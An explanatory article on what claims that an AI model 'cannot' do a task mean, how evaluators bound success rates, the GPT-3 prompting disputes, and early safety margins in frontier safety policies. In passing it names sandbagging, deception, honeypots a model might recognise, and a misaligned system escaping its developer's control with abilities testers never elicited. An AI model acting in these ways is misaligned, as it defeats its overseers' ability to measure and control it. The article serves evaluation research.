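# Claims that an AI model cannot do something, and the safety margins evaluators add to them

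## What it means to say that a model cannot do something

A capability ceiling is a claim that an AI model cannot do a stated task at a stated reliability, whatever method anyone uses to get it to. These models are mostly large language models, programs that learn to continue text by training on huge amounts of it, and that can now also write code and operate computers. Developers make such claims chiefly about dangerous tasks, such as helping a novice produce a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. Their safety policies set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company must put stronger safeguards in place. If a model falls short of a threshold, the company can release it with weaker safeguards. Because tests can miss some of a model's abilities, several policies also include a safety margin, a gap between the measured result and the threshold.

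An argument that a model is safe because it cannot do something is called an inability argument. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) defines this as an argument that a system is incapable of a set of tasks even if no human tries to prevent it from performing them. Developers at that time relied primarily on such arguments when they told the public that their systems could not cause a catastrophe. These assurances depend heavily on what "cannot" means, and people use the word for claims of very different strength.

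### Some method, or every method

Suppose someone pastes forty receipts in three currencies into a model, asks for the total for an expense claim, and gets a wrong answer. She can change the prompt, the text she gives the model, to tell it to list and convert every receipt before adding them up. She can also write a scaffold, a program around the model that gives it one receipt at a time, lets it use a calculator, and keeps a running list in a file. If she has access to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds, she can fine-tune it by training it further on a few hundred correct expense claims. Working to get the best performance out of a model is called elicitation. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance she got in her test and the performance a better method would have gotten from the same model.

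Let E be a set of methods, p(e) the rate at which the model succeeds with method e, and r the lowest rate that counts as being able to do the task. The two claims are then:

- **Can:** for at least one method e in E, p(e) ≥ r.
- **Cannot:** for every method e in E, p(e) < r.

For a fixed model, task, E and r, the claim that the model cannot do the task is the negation of the claim that it can. Two people who disagree about what a model can do may just be considering different sets of methods.

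| Methods in E | What "cannot" asserts about the expense claim | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt | The model fails when asked in these words | Any other wording |
| Every prompt | No wording produces a correct claim | A calculator, a file for notes, a loop |
| Every prompt and scaffold | No wording and no surrounding program produces one | Further training |
| All of these, plus every fine-tune within a budget | Nor does any further training that costs less than the stated sum | A larger budget |

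Widening E makes "cannot" a stronger claim and "can" a weaker one. An evaluator can check the version in the top row in an afternoon, but it is of very little use because the next user will phrase the request differently. No evaluator can exhaustively test the version in the second row, because a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces allows about 10^94 prompts that are twenty pieces long.

The claim in the bottom row has to specify a fine-tuning budget, because unlimited fine-tuning amounts to training a new model, and a claim about what that could achieve is no longer about the model being evaluated. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's programming model Codex, made an early attempt to draw the line. It counted a model as capable of a task if prompting, fine-tuning on far less data than the original training, or directly modifying the model's internals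 could make it perform the task, provided that the technique "harnesses capabilities latent in the model rather than adding new capabilities". Nobody has a sharp test for that proviso. A prompt that contains the finished expense claim supplies the answer, and a prompt that says "work step by step" does not, but fine-tuning on five hundred examples could either teach the model a new skill or bring out one it already had. A cap on data or computing power serves as a substitute for such a test, because a model that picks up a skill from very little training probably had most of it already.

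The rate r matters as much as the set of methods. A language model picks each word at random, with some words more likely than others, so it has at least a minute chance of producing nearly any text, including a correct expense claim. Without a minimum rate, it would be true that a model "can" do almost everything. A lower r makes "cannot" harder to satisfy: a model that gets one claim in three right cannot do the job at r = 50% but can at r = 10%. The clerk cares about the higher rate, but a burglar might accept the lower one, because repetition is itself a method. If a technique works once in 100 tries and the user can easily recognise a success, as a burglar can when a password opens the door, then trying 100 times and keeping what works succeeds 63% of the time (1 − 0.99^100).

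Strictly, one success shows only that the rate is above zero, which is slightly weaker than the common saying that one success proves ability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, hold that a completed task conclusively establishes a capability, and so gives a lower bound on what the system can do. One *method* is enough to establish "can". If it works in ten independent tries out of ten, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the rate is above 74%, without examining the rest of E.

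### What zero successes show

Repeated failures don't prove that a model cannot do a task, because the next prompt may still work. Each failed prompt is only a favourable instance of a universal claim. Karl Popper built his philosophy of science on the asymmetry that a single counterexample refutes such a claim, while no number of favourable instances proves it.

Evaluators sometimes try to shorten the search by testing for a simpler skill. The Codex paper allowed the positive inference that if a model solves task Y, and nothing can solve Y without doing X, then the model can do X. The reverse inference is that a model lacking the simpler skill cannot do the dangerous task. This is valid if its premises hold, but saying that the model lacks the skill is again a claim about every method, and the evaluator must also assume that no route to the task bypasses the skill.

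Repeated failures put a statistical upper bound on a model's success rate. If the tries are independent and each succeeds with probability p under a given method, the chance of no successes in n tries is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly 3/n when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Zero successes in 200 tries therefore put the rate below about 1.5%. A model at that bound would still succeed about 150 times in 10,000 tries, so a rate that is low for one user could still produce many successes across a service with millions of users. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 tries with no successes at 95% confidence, or about 4,600 at 99%.

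Medicine has long used the rule for side effects that nobody has seen yet. When a study reports no serious harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who pool clinical studies, advises checking how thorough the methods for detecting harm were, and how many patients the researchers followed and for how long. The formula includes the number of patients but not the thoroughness of the search, which is the source of most of the uncertainty for AI models. The 1.5% bound applies only to the prompt, scaffold and settings used in those 200 tries, not to any other member of E.

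The trials may also not be independent. A model set to return its single most likely answer produces nearly the same text each time, so an evaluator learns little more from asking one question 200 times than from asking it once. Similarly, twenty tries at each of ten tasks are weaker evidence about the whole class of such tasks than one try at each of 200 tasks.

Testing more methods helps, but for a fixed number of tries it loosens the bound on each method's success rate. Suppose an evaluator runs 50 methods 200 times each, and all 10,000 tries fail. She can say with 95% confidence that all 50 success rates are below about 3.4%. If she had used all 10,000 tries on one method, she could have put its success rate below 0.03%, but she would have learned nothing about the other 49. Neither approach bounds the success rate of a method that nobody has thought of.

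Evaluators can't tell whether the tested methods are varied enough to make up for this, as a large sample can elsewhere, because nobody knows how many ways there are of using a language model. Fifty methods could be most of the useful ones or a small fraction of them. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city in which nobody reports a burglary. The silence is better evidence of a city without burglaries when 99% of residents have answered than when 10% have. Those percentages can be calculated because a census counts the residents.

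Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, worked out which claims a finite test can support. They define a capability over a whole family of tasks, of which the evaluator sees only some. A finite test can support claims about average performance. If the evaluator can draw tasks at random from the distribution she cares about, she can estimate the average to any accuracy she likes by sampling enough of them, without knowing anything about the inside of the model. For a given accuracy, the number of tests needed grows in proportion to the number of testing conditions if the conditions are unrelated, and far more slowly if they overlap enough for one sample to serve them all. Prompting methods seem to fit this framework because each changes only the inputs to a fixed model, but fine-tunes do not, because each changes the model itself.

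Claims about a model's worst case are hard to support by testing. Suppose a model gets all but M of 2^n distinct tasks right. Wu and colleagues proved that, for rich enough classes of models, an evaluator who sees only answers cannot reliably tell this model from a perfect one with many fewer than 2^n/M questions. With a million tasks and ten errors, that is about a hundred thousand questions. The same reasoning applies to a model that fails on all but a handful of inputs, which is the case that someone testing for dangerous abilities has to worry about. The proof covers idealised models (Boolean circuits of bounded size), and a real model may well be more regular, since when one prompt works, similar prompts usually work too. But an evaluator who relies on that regularity is assuming a link between model and task that the test results alone do not establish.

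### The same weights and a newer model

A ceiling is a claim about one model. Suppose the traveller's model fails to produce correct expense claims in March by every method she tries. If a colleague gets correct claims from the same weights in June with a better scaffold, the ceiling was already false in March. If the developer instead releases a new model in June that does the job at the first request, the ceiling may still be true, because the new model has different weights and its success is not evidence that anyone mishandled the old one.

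If a model is said to be unable to do a task and the same weights later do it, the original test was wrong because it failed to elicit the ability. Success by a successor model instead shows how fast the field is moving, and perhaps how soon a safety decision will need revision. A tally of "things people said AI could not do" that mixes the two will make evaluators look worse than they were.

Companies update the weights behind a product name, so "the same model" has to mean the same version. A fine-tuned copy also has different weights, so its success refutes a claim that the original model cannot do a task only if the claim covered that much fine-tuning. Some claims cover more than one model. "Language models cannot do arithmetic" is about all language models and all methods, so any language model that can do arithmetic refutes it, including one released after the claim was made.

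The set E in a strong ceiling includes methods that nobody has invented yet. While a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can retest it when a new technique appears, and can restrict or withdraw it. Once the weights are public, the claim has to hold against any method that anyone devises later.

### What the model would do if it tried

A model can also fail a task by refusing it, a case the discussion so far has left out. If a tester asks a model to write a computer virus and it declines, she learns something about how it responds to such requests but almost nothing about whether it could write one.

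The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) sets out the conditional analysis, a standard philosophical account on which someone has the ability to do A if and only if she would do A if she tried. Someone can have an ability without using it, much as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it. The entry also separates general from specific ability. A trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racquet has the general ability to serve but not the specific ability to serve now. Similarly, a model may be able to produce the virus even if a perfect content filter prevents the filtered system from producing it.

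Applying the analysis to software requires a definition of "trying" that works for a thing that may have no intentions. On the conditional account of model ability, a model counts as trying to do a task when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task. It is able to do the task if, under some set of conditions (prompt, sampling method and so on), it reliably succeeds whenever it tries. A simple behavioural test can show whether a model is trying. If the task is to add up receipts, changing one amount should change the total, and shuffling the receipts should not. A model that passes both checks is adding up the receipts, even if it adds them wrongly. A model that gives the right total because the prompt contained it fails the first check, so its correct answer does not count.

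Counting refusals as failed attempts makes the upper bound on a model's ability too low. Suppose a model has no successes in 200 attempts at a dangerous task, but it refused in 180 of them. Using all 200 attempts gives a 95% upper bound of 1.5% on its success rate. Only the other 20 are evidence about ability, and they put the bound on its success rate when it tries at about 14%. Refusals are easy to spot and discard, but sandbagging, deliberate underperformance on a test, is much harder to tell from a genuine failure.

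In 1968, Keith Lehrer objected to the conditional analysis by pointing to agents who cannot try. Someone with a phobia of red sweets would succeed in taking one if she tried, but she cannot bring herself to try, and most people would say that she cannot take one. Similarly, if safety training were so thorough that no prompt could get a model to try to create a virus, the conditional "if it tried, it would succeed" might still be true. The analysis would then credit the model with an ability that no user can bring out. Defenders can amend the analysis by requiring that the model would succeed through some action practically available to it, meaning one it is reasonably likely to take.

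The amendment brings back the set E, since what is available to a model depends on what people may do to it. The perfectly trained model cannot write the virus if E contains only prompts, but it can if E includes a small amount of fine-tuning that removes the refusals. The conditional account is therefore most useful for deciding which attempts to count, and evaluators must still choose E on other grounds. Safety evaluators should also count memorised answers, which the account excludes. Excluding them is sensible when testing whether a model can reason, but a weapon recipe recited from training data works as well as one the model derived.

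### Claims about what a model would not do

Developers also claim that a model *would not* do certain things, such as deceive its users or plant faults in their code. These claims are about the model's propensities, the term *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses for systematic tendencies to produce particular behaviours.

Claims about what a model would do have the same form, with a set of situations S in place of the set of methods E. "The model would do X" means that it does X at some rate that matters in at least one situation in S, and "the model would not do X" means that it stays below that rate in every situation in S. The 2021 Codex paper counted a model as misaligned with its user if in *some* case it gives an output the user does not want, while it is capable of the wanted output and of telling which one the user wants. Under this definition, one case is enough to show that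 a model is misaligned, but calling it aligned is a claim about all cases. The researchers produced such a case of misalignment by giving Codex prompts that contained code with subtle bugs. Codex then wrote worse code than it did after clean examples, the difference grew with the size of the model, and an explicit instruction to write correct code helped only a little.

The charge against Codex also assumes that the model can write better code, and it would fail if the model could not. The researchers inferred this ability from the cleaner code it wrote elsewhere, but conceded that buggy prompts might impair that ability. They thought this unlikely to matter much, because the public code Codex was trained on contains many bugs.

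The implications for testing are much the same on both sides. Barnett and Thiergart discuss honeypots, staged situations in which a model could do harm and seemingly get away with it. They argue that harmful behaviour in a honeypot can reveal misalignment, but that its absence can never give robust evidence of alignment. The rule of three applies as before, so 200 honeypots without an incident put the incident rate below 1.5% for honeypots of that sort. Testing can measure average behaviour under a known pattern of use, but generally not the worst case over all situations.

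The parallel breaks down over the size of the set. When the worry is misuse, somebody has to do the misusing, with a certain amount of skill, money and access to the model. The evaluator can cut E down to what that attacker could try. Barnett and Thiergart, who are otherwise sceptical of ceilings, accept that this works in principle: evaluators need only be better than the attackers at finding dangerous abilities. They can give themselves a head start with a version of the model that has had no safety training, or with fine-tuning that outsiders cannot do. The head start disappears if the weights leak, and against a state's intelligence service evaluators may never have had one. Against an amateur with a chat window, "cannot, by any method open to him" is a claim that a good laboratory could support. (Whether tests can ever support more than that is a matter of dispute.)

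There is no obvious comparable limit on the situations a widely used model will meet, since no attacker's budget restricts them. Barnett and Thiergart require that a safe system's propensities cause no harm "even in novel situations". Evaluators also have no easy way to test under conditions more extreme than those in real use. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* describes capability as monotonic, meaning that more of it consistently improves performance. A model that fails an easy version of a task with generous help will therefore probably fail the hard version with less help. Propensities are not monotonic, because too much and too little of the same tendency can both do damage. For example, a model might be too deferential to its user in one setting and too headstrong in another. Good behaviour in one extreme situation therefore would not show that the model behaves well in all others.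 If the model can recognise a test, the test may also differ from a real situation in the respect that matters.

The limit that makes misuse ceilings manageable also disappears when the concern is that a system will act on its own. The relevant methods are then those the system itself could find, and Barnett and Thiergart point out that a misaligned system might use abilities that its human testers never managed to bring out. A claim that such a system cannot escape its developer's control is worded as a claim about ability, but it is as open in scope as a claim about motives.

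## Early verdicts on GPT-3 and the prompts that reversed them, 2020 to 2023

In the summer of 2020, OpenAI gave testers from a waiting list access to GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights. Within weeks, some of them had published verdicts on what it could not do, and others had got it to do some of those things by changing the prompt. These are early, well-documented cases of people claiming a limit on what a model could do after trying very few methods. Newer models have long since replaced GPT-3, and its failures don't show what current systems can do.

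OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only to predict how a text continues, not to answer questions or follow instructions. A user therefore had to write the opening of a document whose likely continuation was what she wanted. If the output was nonsense, the fault could lie with either the model or the opening.

### Grape juice and one-eyed suns

The best-known negative verdict came in August 2020, when MIT Technology Review published *GPT-3, Bloviator* by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and entrepreneur, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University. They gave the model short stories to continue. In one, a thirsty person with a cold pours a little grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 wrote that the drinker was now dead. In another, GPT-3 had a lawyer with stained trousers go to court in a bathing suit. Marcus and Davis concluded that the model had learned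 how words relate to each other but had almost no idea how they relate to the world. They wrote that another of their stories, about a child who already owns a toy top, was still beyond AI language technology as a whole, although it came from a 1972 doctoral thesis.

Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis tested GPT-3 in 2020 through a colleague, because OpenAI had not given them access. They designed their questions to be hard and tried them first on AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game built on a version of GPT-3, dropping any that the game handled well. Failures on questions chosen this way are good counterexamples to the claim that GPT-3 reasons reliably, but they can't show how often it fails.

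Marcus and Davis reported one reversal themselves. They put the juice story inside a longer prompt, which explained that some mixtures are dangerous and others are fine, and gave GPT-3 two answers to choose from. It picked "safe". This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a random guess would have been "safe" half the time.

Kevin Lacker, a software engineer, had published a more cautious verdict in July, in *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*. GPT-3 did well on trivia and many commonsense questions, so he tried questions that nobody would ask. It answered that the sun has one eye, and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. Lacker concluded that the model did not quite know how to say that a question was nonsense.

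He also found GPT-3 bad at any task that took several steps. It gave 9,099 as the number before 10,000, and when he asked it to reverse a list of eight numbers, it put them in the wrong order. Yet it could write a correct line of code for reversing any list. A scaffold that ran this line would have produced the right answer without any change to the model's weights.

### "Not the absence"

The usual reply to such verdicts was that the tester had not tried hard enough. Arram Sabeti wrote in a post titled *GPT-3* (2020) that a failure proves only that the prompt did not work. The essayist Gwern Branwen, who had tested the model at length that June, wrote, "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Sampling here means having the model generate text. A forum user copied the line into *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020) on 18 July. Branwen added that when GPT-3 had failed him,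 he had nearly always found a prompt and settings that worked. He thought critics should have asked whether any prompt worked, rather than whether a given one did.

One of his reasons was that a model trained to continue text will also continue bad text. People on the internet are often wrong, so a good imitation of their writing has to include their mistakes. nost (2021) made the argument at greater length in *larger language models may disappoint you*, saying that much of the skill of predicting text lies in working out which mistakes the writer is about to make, and then making them. A prompt that reads as if an ignorant person wrote it will therefore bring out less than the model could do.

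In 2020, a forum user was using GPT-3 to run a story in which the reader questions Stephen Hawking. When asked how many cookies there are on three plates with one cookie each, the Hawking character said eight. GPT-3 then wrote the reader's next line too, in which the reader told Hawking that he was wrong and the answer was three, so the same model produced both the mistake and the correction.

The other reason is chance. A single answer is one random draw from many possible answers, so a model that is usually right can still be wrong in the one answer somebody shares. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks unlikely word-pieces. At zero, the model always picks the most likely one, and if this leads to a wrong answer, it will do so every time. A contributor to *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, a forum thread, pointed out that this can happen even when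 generating several answers at a higher temperature and ranking them would almost always find the right one. He said some of the failures people were sharing at the time were of this kind.

Putting commas in long numbers also greatly improved GPT-3's arithmetic, because the commas changed how the numbers were split into tokens.

Better prompts also changed results on standard benchmarks. OpenAI had reported that GPT-3 scored below chance on Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Other users later raised the score above 70% with a better prompt. nost thought that OpenAI's researchers had used the first reasonable wording that came to mind.

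The first half of the dictum, that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge, is too generous. A right answer proves knowledge only if the model was unlikely to guess it, so the juice question, which has two options, settles little. The second half, that sampling cannot prove the absence of knowledge, is logically right, but some negative results are much better evidence than others. Gwern tested parity, the task of saying whether a string of digits contains an odd or an even number of ones, by looking at the model's probabilities instead of sampling answers. They stayed at almost exactly 50:50 however many worked examples he added. This result covers only the prompts he tried, but it is far better evidence than a handful of wrong answers because it rules out bad luck in sampling and shows no sign that the examples were helping.

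### Teaching GPT-3 to reject nonsense

Lacker had begun every session with OpenAI's default prompt for questions and answers, which contained five sensible questions, each with a straight answer. The most likely continuation of such a document is another straight answer, whatever the next question is. He warned that the model's behaviour can change drastically with the prompt.

Nick Cammarata, who worked at OpenAI, rewrote the opening of the prompt to describe a conversation between a human and a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense, and included two examples of nonsense. GPT-3 then rejected Lacker's question about how many bonks are in a quoit. Cammarata said that he had not tried many prompts and might have been lucky, so Sabeti ran a larger test, which he described in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*.

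With Cammarata's prompt, the model gave a probability of about 36% to "yo", the first word of a reply rejecting the bonks question. The next most likely word, at 17.5%, began a sentence stating that a quoit has two bonks. Whether GPT-3 appeared able to reject the question therefore depended on the temperature setting. At zero it would reject the question every time, while at one it would start to do so about one time in three.

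Sabeti set the temperature to zero and added more examples of both kinds to the prompt. GPT-3 rejected 14 of 15 nonsense questions. It missed one about the volume of a square, a mistake people also make. It accepted 29 of 36 sensible questions, including one about how hard drives work that it had rejected at first. Sabeti noticed that every example in his prompt beginning with "How" was nonsense, added two sensible "How" questions, and counted the second try.

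The seven rejections of sensible questions matter for judging the new prompt, because a program that replied "yo be real" to everything would score 15 out of 15 on nonsense. Five of the seven were questions nobody could answer, such as what Cleopatra had for breakfast on the day she met Caesar. Sabeti also wrote eight sensible questions that closely resembled the nonsense in his prompt, and GPT-3 accepted only two. For example, the prompt included a question about rocks learning to play the piano, and GPT-3 rejected a question about where people learn to play it.

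The argument started up again in 2022, when the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and his colleague David Bender published a new set of absurd questions and GPT-3's earnest answers to them. They saw a "mind-boggling hollowness" behind the fluent text. A forum user called rictic replied in *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* (2022). He used a one-sentence instruction to say "yo be real" to nonsense, flipped a coin to decide whether each question would be sensible or absurd, and published his only attempt. GPT-3 told the two kinds apart reliably. (One of the absurd questions, about the record for crossing the English Channel on foot, turned out to have something close to a sensible answer, since a refugee had walked nearly all the way through the tunnel in 2015.)

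Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones rather than sense from nonsense, so he wrote questions that were odd but meaningful. He reworded rictic's prompt to allow a third reply, "I don't know", and added three examples. GPT-3 still answered "yo be real" when he asked whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system, and whether any Dutch landscape painting is within a mile of a hot dog stand. It answered "I don't know" when he asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet, and whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address. Where it gave an answer, it got five right and two wrong. Davis judged that it did better than chance, on a very small sample, but was certainly not reliable.

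His result also consists of failures under one prompt, so the dictum applies to it as much as to Lacker's. In the comments on rictic's post, one user reported similar over-rejection. Another reran those questions at a higher temperature, generating 20 answers to each and keeping the one to which GPT-3 assigned the highest probability. It then mostly replied that there was no record of the thing asked about, which was often the right response. It also rejected a sensible question about fitting ten elephants into a Tesla, which it had answered correctly before.

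A different commenter argued that rictic's instruction had made the task easier by announcing that nonsense was coming. He guessed that a model might put the chance of a nonsense question at about 1 in 10,000 in ordinary text and 1 in 3 after the announcement. To reach 80% confidence that a question is nonsense, the model would then need evidence that favours nonsense by a factor of 8, compared with about 40,000 without the announcement. A few shallow cues, such as two words that rarely occur together, could supply a factor of 8 but hardly 40,000. This is a good reason to doubt that the prompt revealed understanding, but not to doubt that GPT-3 could do the task with the instruction, and a ceiling on what a model can do has to cover every method of getting it to do the task.

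The claim that GPT-3 cannot reject nonsense questions was false in July 2020, as Cammarata's prompt showed. These prompts raised the apparent limit on its performance but did not refute the stronger claim that GPT-3 cannot reliably tell nonsense questions from unusual but sensible ones. Nobody searched very hard for a prompt that would.

The 2022 results also come from a later model, since rictic used text-davinci-002 and Lacker tested the original GPT-3. Only the 2020 reruns bear directly on Lacker's verdict. Outsiders could not always tell which weights they were using. *Is Open AI Cooking the Books on GPT-3?* (2022) describes a sceptic who asked GPT-3 four times whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with closed eyes, and got four contradictory answers. He suspected that OpenAI had people patching failures that critics publicised. If so, a later success might have come from different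 weights.

### Sorting five numbers

It is hard to say exactly what counts as nonsense, but a sorted list is either right or wrong. In the forum debate that followed nost's essay, an experimenter reported how often GPT-3 could sort a list of five whole numbers under three prompts:

| How the prompt presented the task | Lists sorted correctly |
|---|---|
| A description in plain English, no examples | 28% |
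| Ten solved examples | 50% |
| The style of documentation for the Python programming language, no examples | 76% |

The Python prompt didn't explain how to sort, yet it produced much better results than ten worked examples. It probably didn't teach the model anything. It changed the kind of document GPT-3 was continuing, and in documents about code a sorted list usually follows an unsorted one. An evaluator who stopped after the first prompt would have estimated the model's ability at little more than a third of what the third prompt showed.

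A sceptical reply in the same debate was that GPT-3 had no sorting procedure. It might hold compressed memories of many programming tutorials with short lists in them, and a blend of those would usually come out sorted. On this view, the model's dependence on wording was evidence that it had not learned a rule, because it should be able to apply a learned rule however anyone asks. This explanation would predict trouble with long lists or unfamiliar items. It does not change the ceiling for lists of five small numbers, since the model sorted three in four of them whether or not the explanation is right.

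### Writing out the steps

Lacker had guessed that repeated logical operations do not suit the structure of a neural network. This was partly right. A model like GPT-3 does a fixed amount of computation for each word-piece it produces. If a user asks for the total of several receipts and the model begins its reply with the total, it has to do all the adding before it writes the first digit. If it writes a subtotal first, it can read that subtotal when working out the next one. The written text serves as memory, so each step only has to be small enough for the model to manage in one go.

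Early users had already discovered that GPT-3 could solve some arithmetic problems one step at a time in a dialogue, though it failed the same problems when asked for the answer straight away. Researchers had tried something similar. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), a survey, describes earlier work with "scratchpads", in which models wrote out intermediate computations, mostly for programs.

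*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) made the technique widely known. An ordinary prompt with examples contains pairs of questions and answers. Wei and colleagues added the reasoning that led from each question to its answer. They tested this on three large models, and it significantly improved results on arithmetic, commonsense reasoning and symbol manipulation without any change to the models' weights.

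With eight such examples, Google's PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights, reached the best accuracy then known on GSM8K, a benchmark of mathematical word problems. It beat a fine-tuned GPT-3 with a verifier, a second model that scores candidate answers. PaLM was much larger than GPT-3, so the record does not isolate the effect of the prompt. The improvement within each model matters more to the argument about ceilings.

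Eight worked examples might teach a model a method as well as bring out one it already had. Later in 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues removed most of this doubt by replacing the examples with one sentence, "Let's think step by step." This made large models write out their reasoning, as *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) also describes, and raised their scores on reasoning tests. The sentence contains no information about any particular problem, so whatever the model used to solve the problems was already in its weights.

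Written steps probably help for Gwern's reason as well. In ordinary text, an answer that follows careful working is more likely to be right than one given without it, so a model imitating the careful writer should do better. But a mistake also becomes part of the text, and the model tends to build on it. If each of ten steps is right 90% of the time, all ten are right only about 35% of the time, compared with about 90% of the time if each step is right 99% of the time. This may partly explain why Wei and colleagues found that the ability emerged only in sufficiently large models.

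### An ability that needs the right wording

In 2020, Marcus and Davis already had a reply to anyone who got a correct answer from GPT-3 by changing the prompt. They argued that nobody can know in advance which wording will give the right answer. The person who reworded the juice question already knew that the mixture was safe. Without knowing that, she would have had one answer in which the drinker died and another in which the drink was pleasant, and no way to choose between them.

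nost, who thought that prompting badly underestimates models, accepted a related point. Somebody who tries one prompt after another, and uses her own knowledge of the task to fix each one, is no longer testing a machine. She is testing a machine and a person together. A fair check is to settle the wording on some questions and then count only new ones, which Sabeti did not quite do with his hard drives.

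The long prompt around the juice story had corrected the answer to one question, whereas "Let's think step by step" helped with whole classes of problems that its inventors had not written. The sceptics' reply is strong against the juice prompt, but it is weak against a sentence that a user can add every time without knowing any of the answers.

How much a model's sensitivity to wording matters depends on what the user wants. Suppose one wording in fifty gets a model to do a task. For a customer who picks a wording at random and has to rely on the result, the model will fail 98% of the time. Somebody who wants working attack code can test each attempt by running it, then reuse the wording that works or post it for others. Safety evaluators therefore have to count even abilities that are too unreliable for a customer to depend on.

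But a novice who asks for instructions to make a toxin and gets fifty conflicting versions may be unable to tell which is right, much like the drinker who got two verdicts on her juice. Checking them might take a laboratory and skills he doesn't have, and a wrong choice could poison him. An ability that appears under only one wording in fifty is therefore less dangerous for such tasks than in a field where a computer can check the answer immediately.

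## The first safety margins, 2023 to 2024

By 2023, AI companies had good reason to expect that someone would eventually get a model to do more than their own testers had, but they still had to decide when to pause training and when to add safeguards. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was the first major company to publish a policy that addressed this problem with numbers. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) took effect on 19 September 2023, and Google DeepMind published its own framework the following May. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) counted only three companies with detailed policies, which were Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

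### Six times, four times and three months

Anthropic sorted models into AI safety levels, loosely based on the levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. It put Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2. A level 3 model would substantially increase the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, or would show early signs of being able to copy itself and keep itself running. Anthropic promised not to train such a model until it had much better protection against theft of the weights, and not to release one without stronger safeguards against misuse.

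A company can train a model past a dangerous level of capability without noticing, because the model keeps improving during training and serious tests take a long time. Anthropic therefore planned warning tests that a model should pass before it reaches that level, with a target gap of 6x in effective compute. It promised to repeat the tests after every 4x increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and also every three months.

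Anthropic defined effective compute as roughly the computation that training a model would have taken without any improvements to pretraining or fine-tuning techniques. Suppose a company doubles its training computation and also finds an algorithm that gets the same result from half as much. Its effective compute has gone up fourfold, so a test is due. Anthropic planned to track effective compute through a measure such as the model's error in predicting text it had not seen.

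Anthropic said it made the 6x margin larger than the interval between tests so that training could continue safely while evaluators were still testing. The margin was therefore mainly an allowance for overshooting between tests, while the tests every three months were meant to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. Anthropic dealt with elicitation largely in other parts of the policy. A model counted as level 3 if it could reach that level through further work, using the best techniques Anthropic knew of, for less than 1% of its training cost. A model also passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, because Anthropic expected a 10% success rate to be easy to raise.

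The margin also allowed for some under-elicitation. Anthropic relied on it when testing models that had not finished fine-tuning. If the company discovered that it had under-elicited a model already on sale, it would stop supplying new customers, but it expected that it would usually not need to withdraw the model, because of the margin.

Anthropic listed five sample tasks for testing autonomy, such as writing a simple worm that spreads to undefended machines. Each was meant to take a human expert between two and eight hours. A model would trigger the warning by passing at least half of them, and Anthropic said this 50% threshold was how it implemented the margin. It gave no measurements showing that passing half the tasks corresponded to a sixfold margin, and the tasks were placeholders, so the 6x was a design goal. The rule of one success in ten can also miss a model with a true success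 rate of 10%, which will fail all ten tries about 35% of the time (0.9^10).

Google DeepMind announced its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 May 2024 in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024). Under the framework, the company called its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and aimed to test models for every 6x increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It would design warning tests that it was confident a model would pass before coming within 6x in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of a threshold. It estimated that a 6x increase corresponds to a model about 2 to 2.5 times larger.

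DeepMind's margin and interval were the same size, so a model that narrowly failed a warning test could reach the threshold just as the next test fell due. The framework also treated computation and fine-tuning as alternatives, though a model could use up most of both allowances at once. DeepMind's thresholds, like Anthropic's, already included some elicitation, because they counted abilities that would result from "any reasonably foreseeable" fine-tuning and scaffolding. *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious*, a forum post, pointed out that the intervals were an aim and not a commitment.

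These figures apply only to the first versions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had reached version 3.4 by July 2026, and *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* discusses an update from April.

### What a better method is worth in compute

A margin of 6x in effective compute is useful against better elicitation only if someone knows how large an increase in effective compute better elicitation is equivalent to. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made the first broad attempt to estimate this in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed techniques for improving a model after its initial training, which they called post-training enhancements, and sorted them into five types: tools, prompting, scaffolding, ways of choosing among several answers, and better data for fine-tuning.

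Benchmarks are hard to compare, because ten extra points on a mathematics test may represent a much larger improvement than ten on a trivia quiz. Davidson and colleagues converted all the improvements into one unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which they calculated as follows:

1. Measure the performance of a model trained with computation C, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance of a model trained with the same C, with the enhancement.
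3. Estimate C′, the computation that a model without the enhancement would need to match the second result.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If an enhancement has a gain of 5, it helps as much on that benchmark as training with five times the computation.

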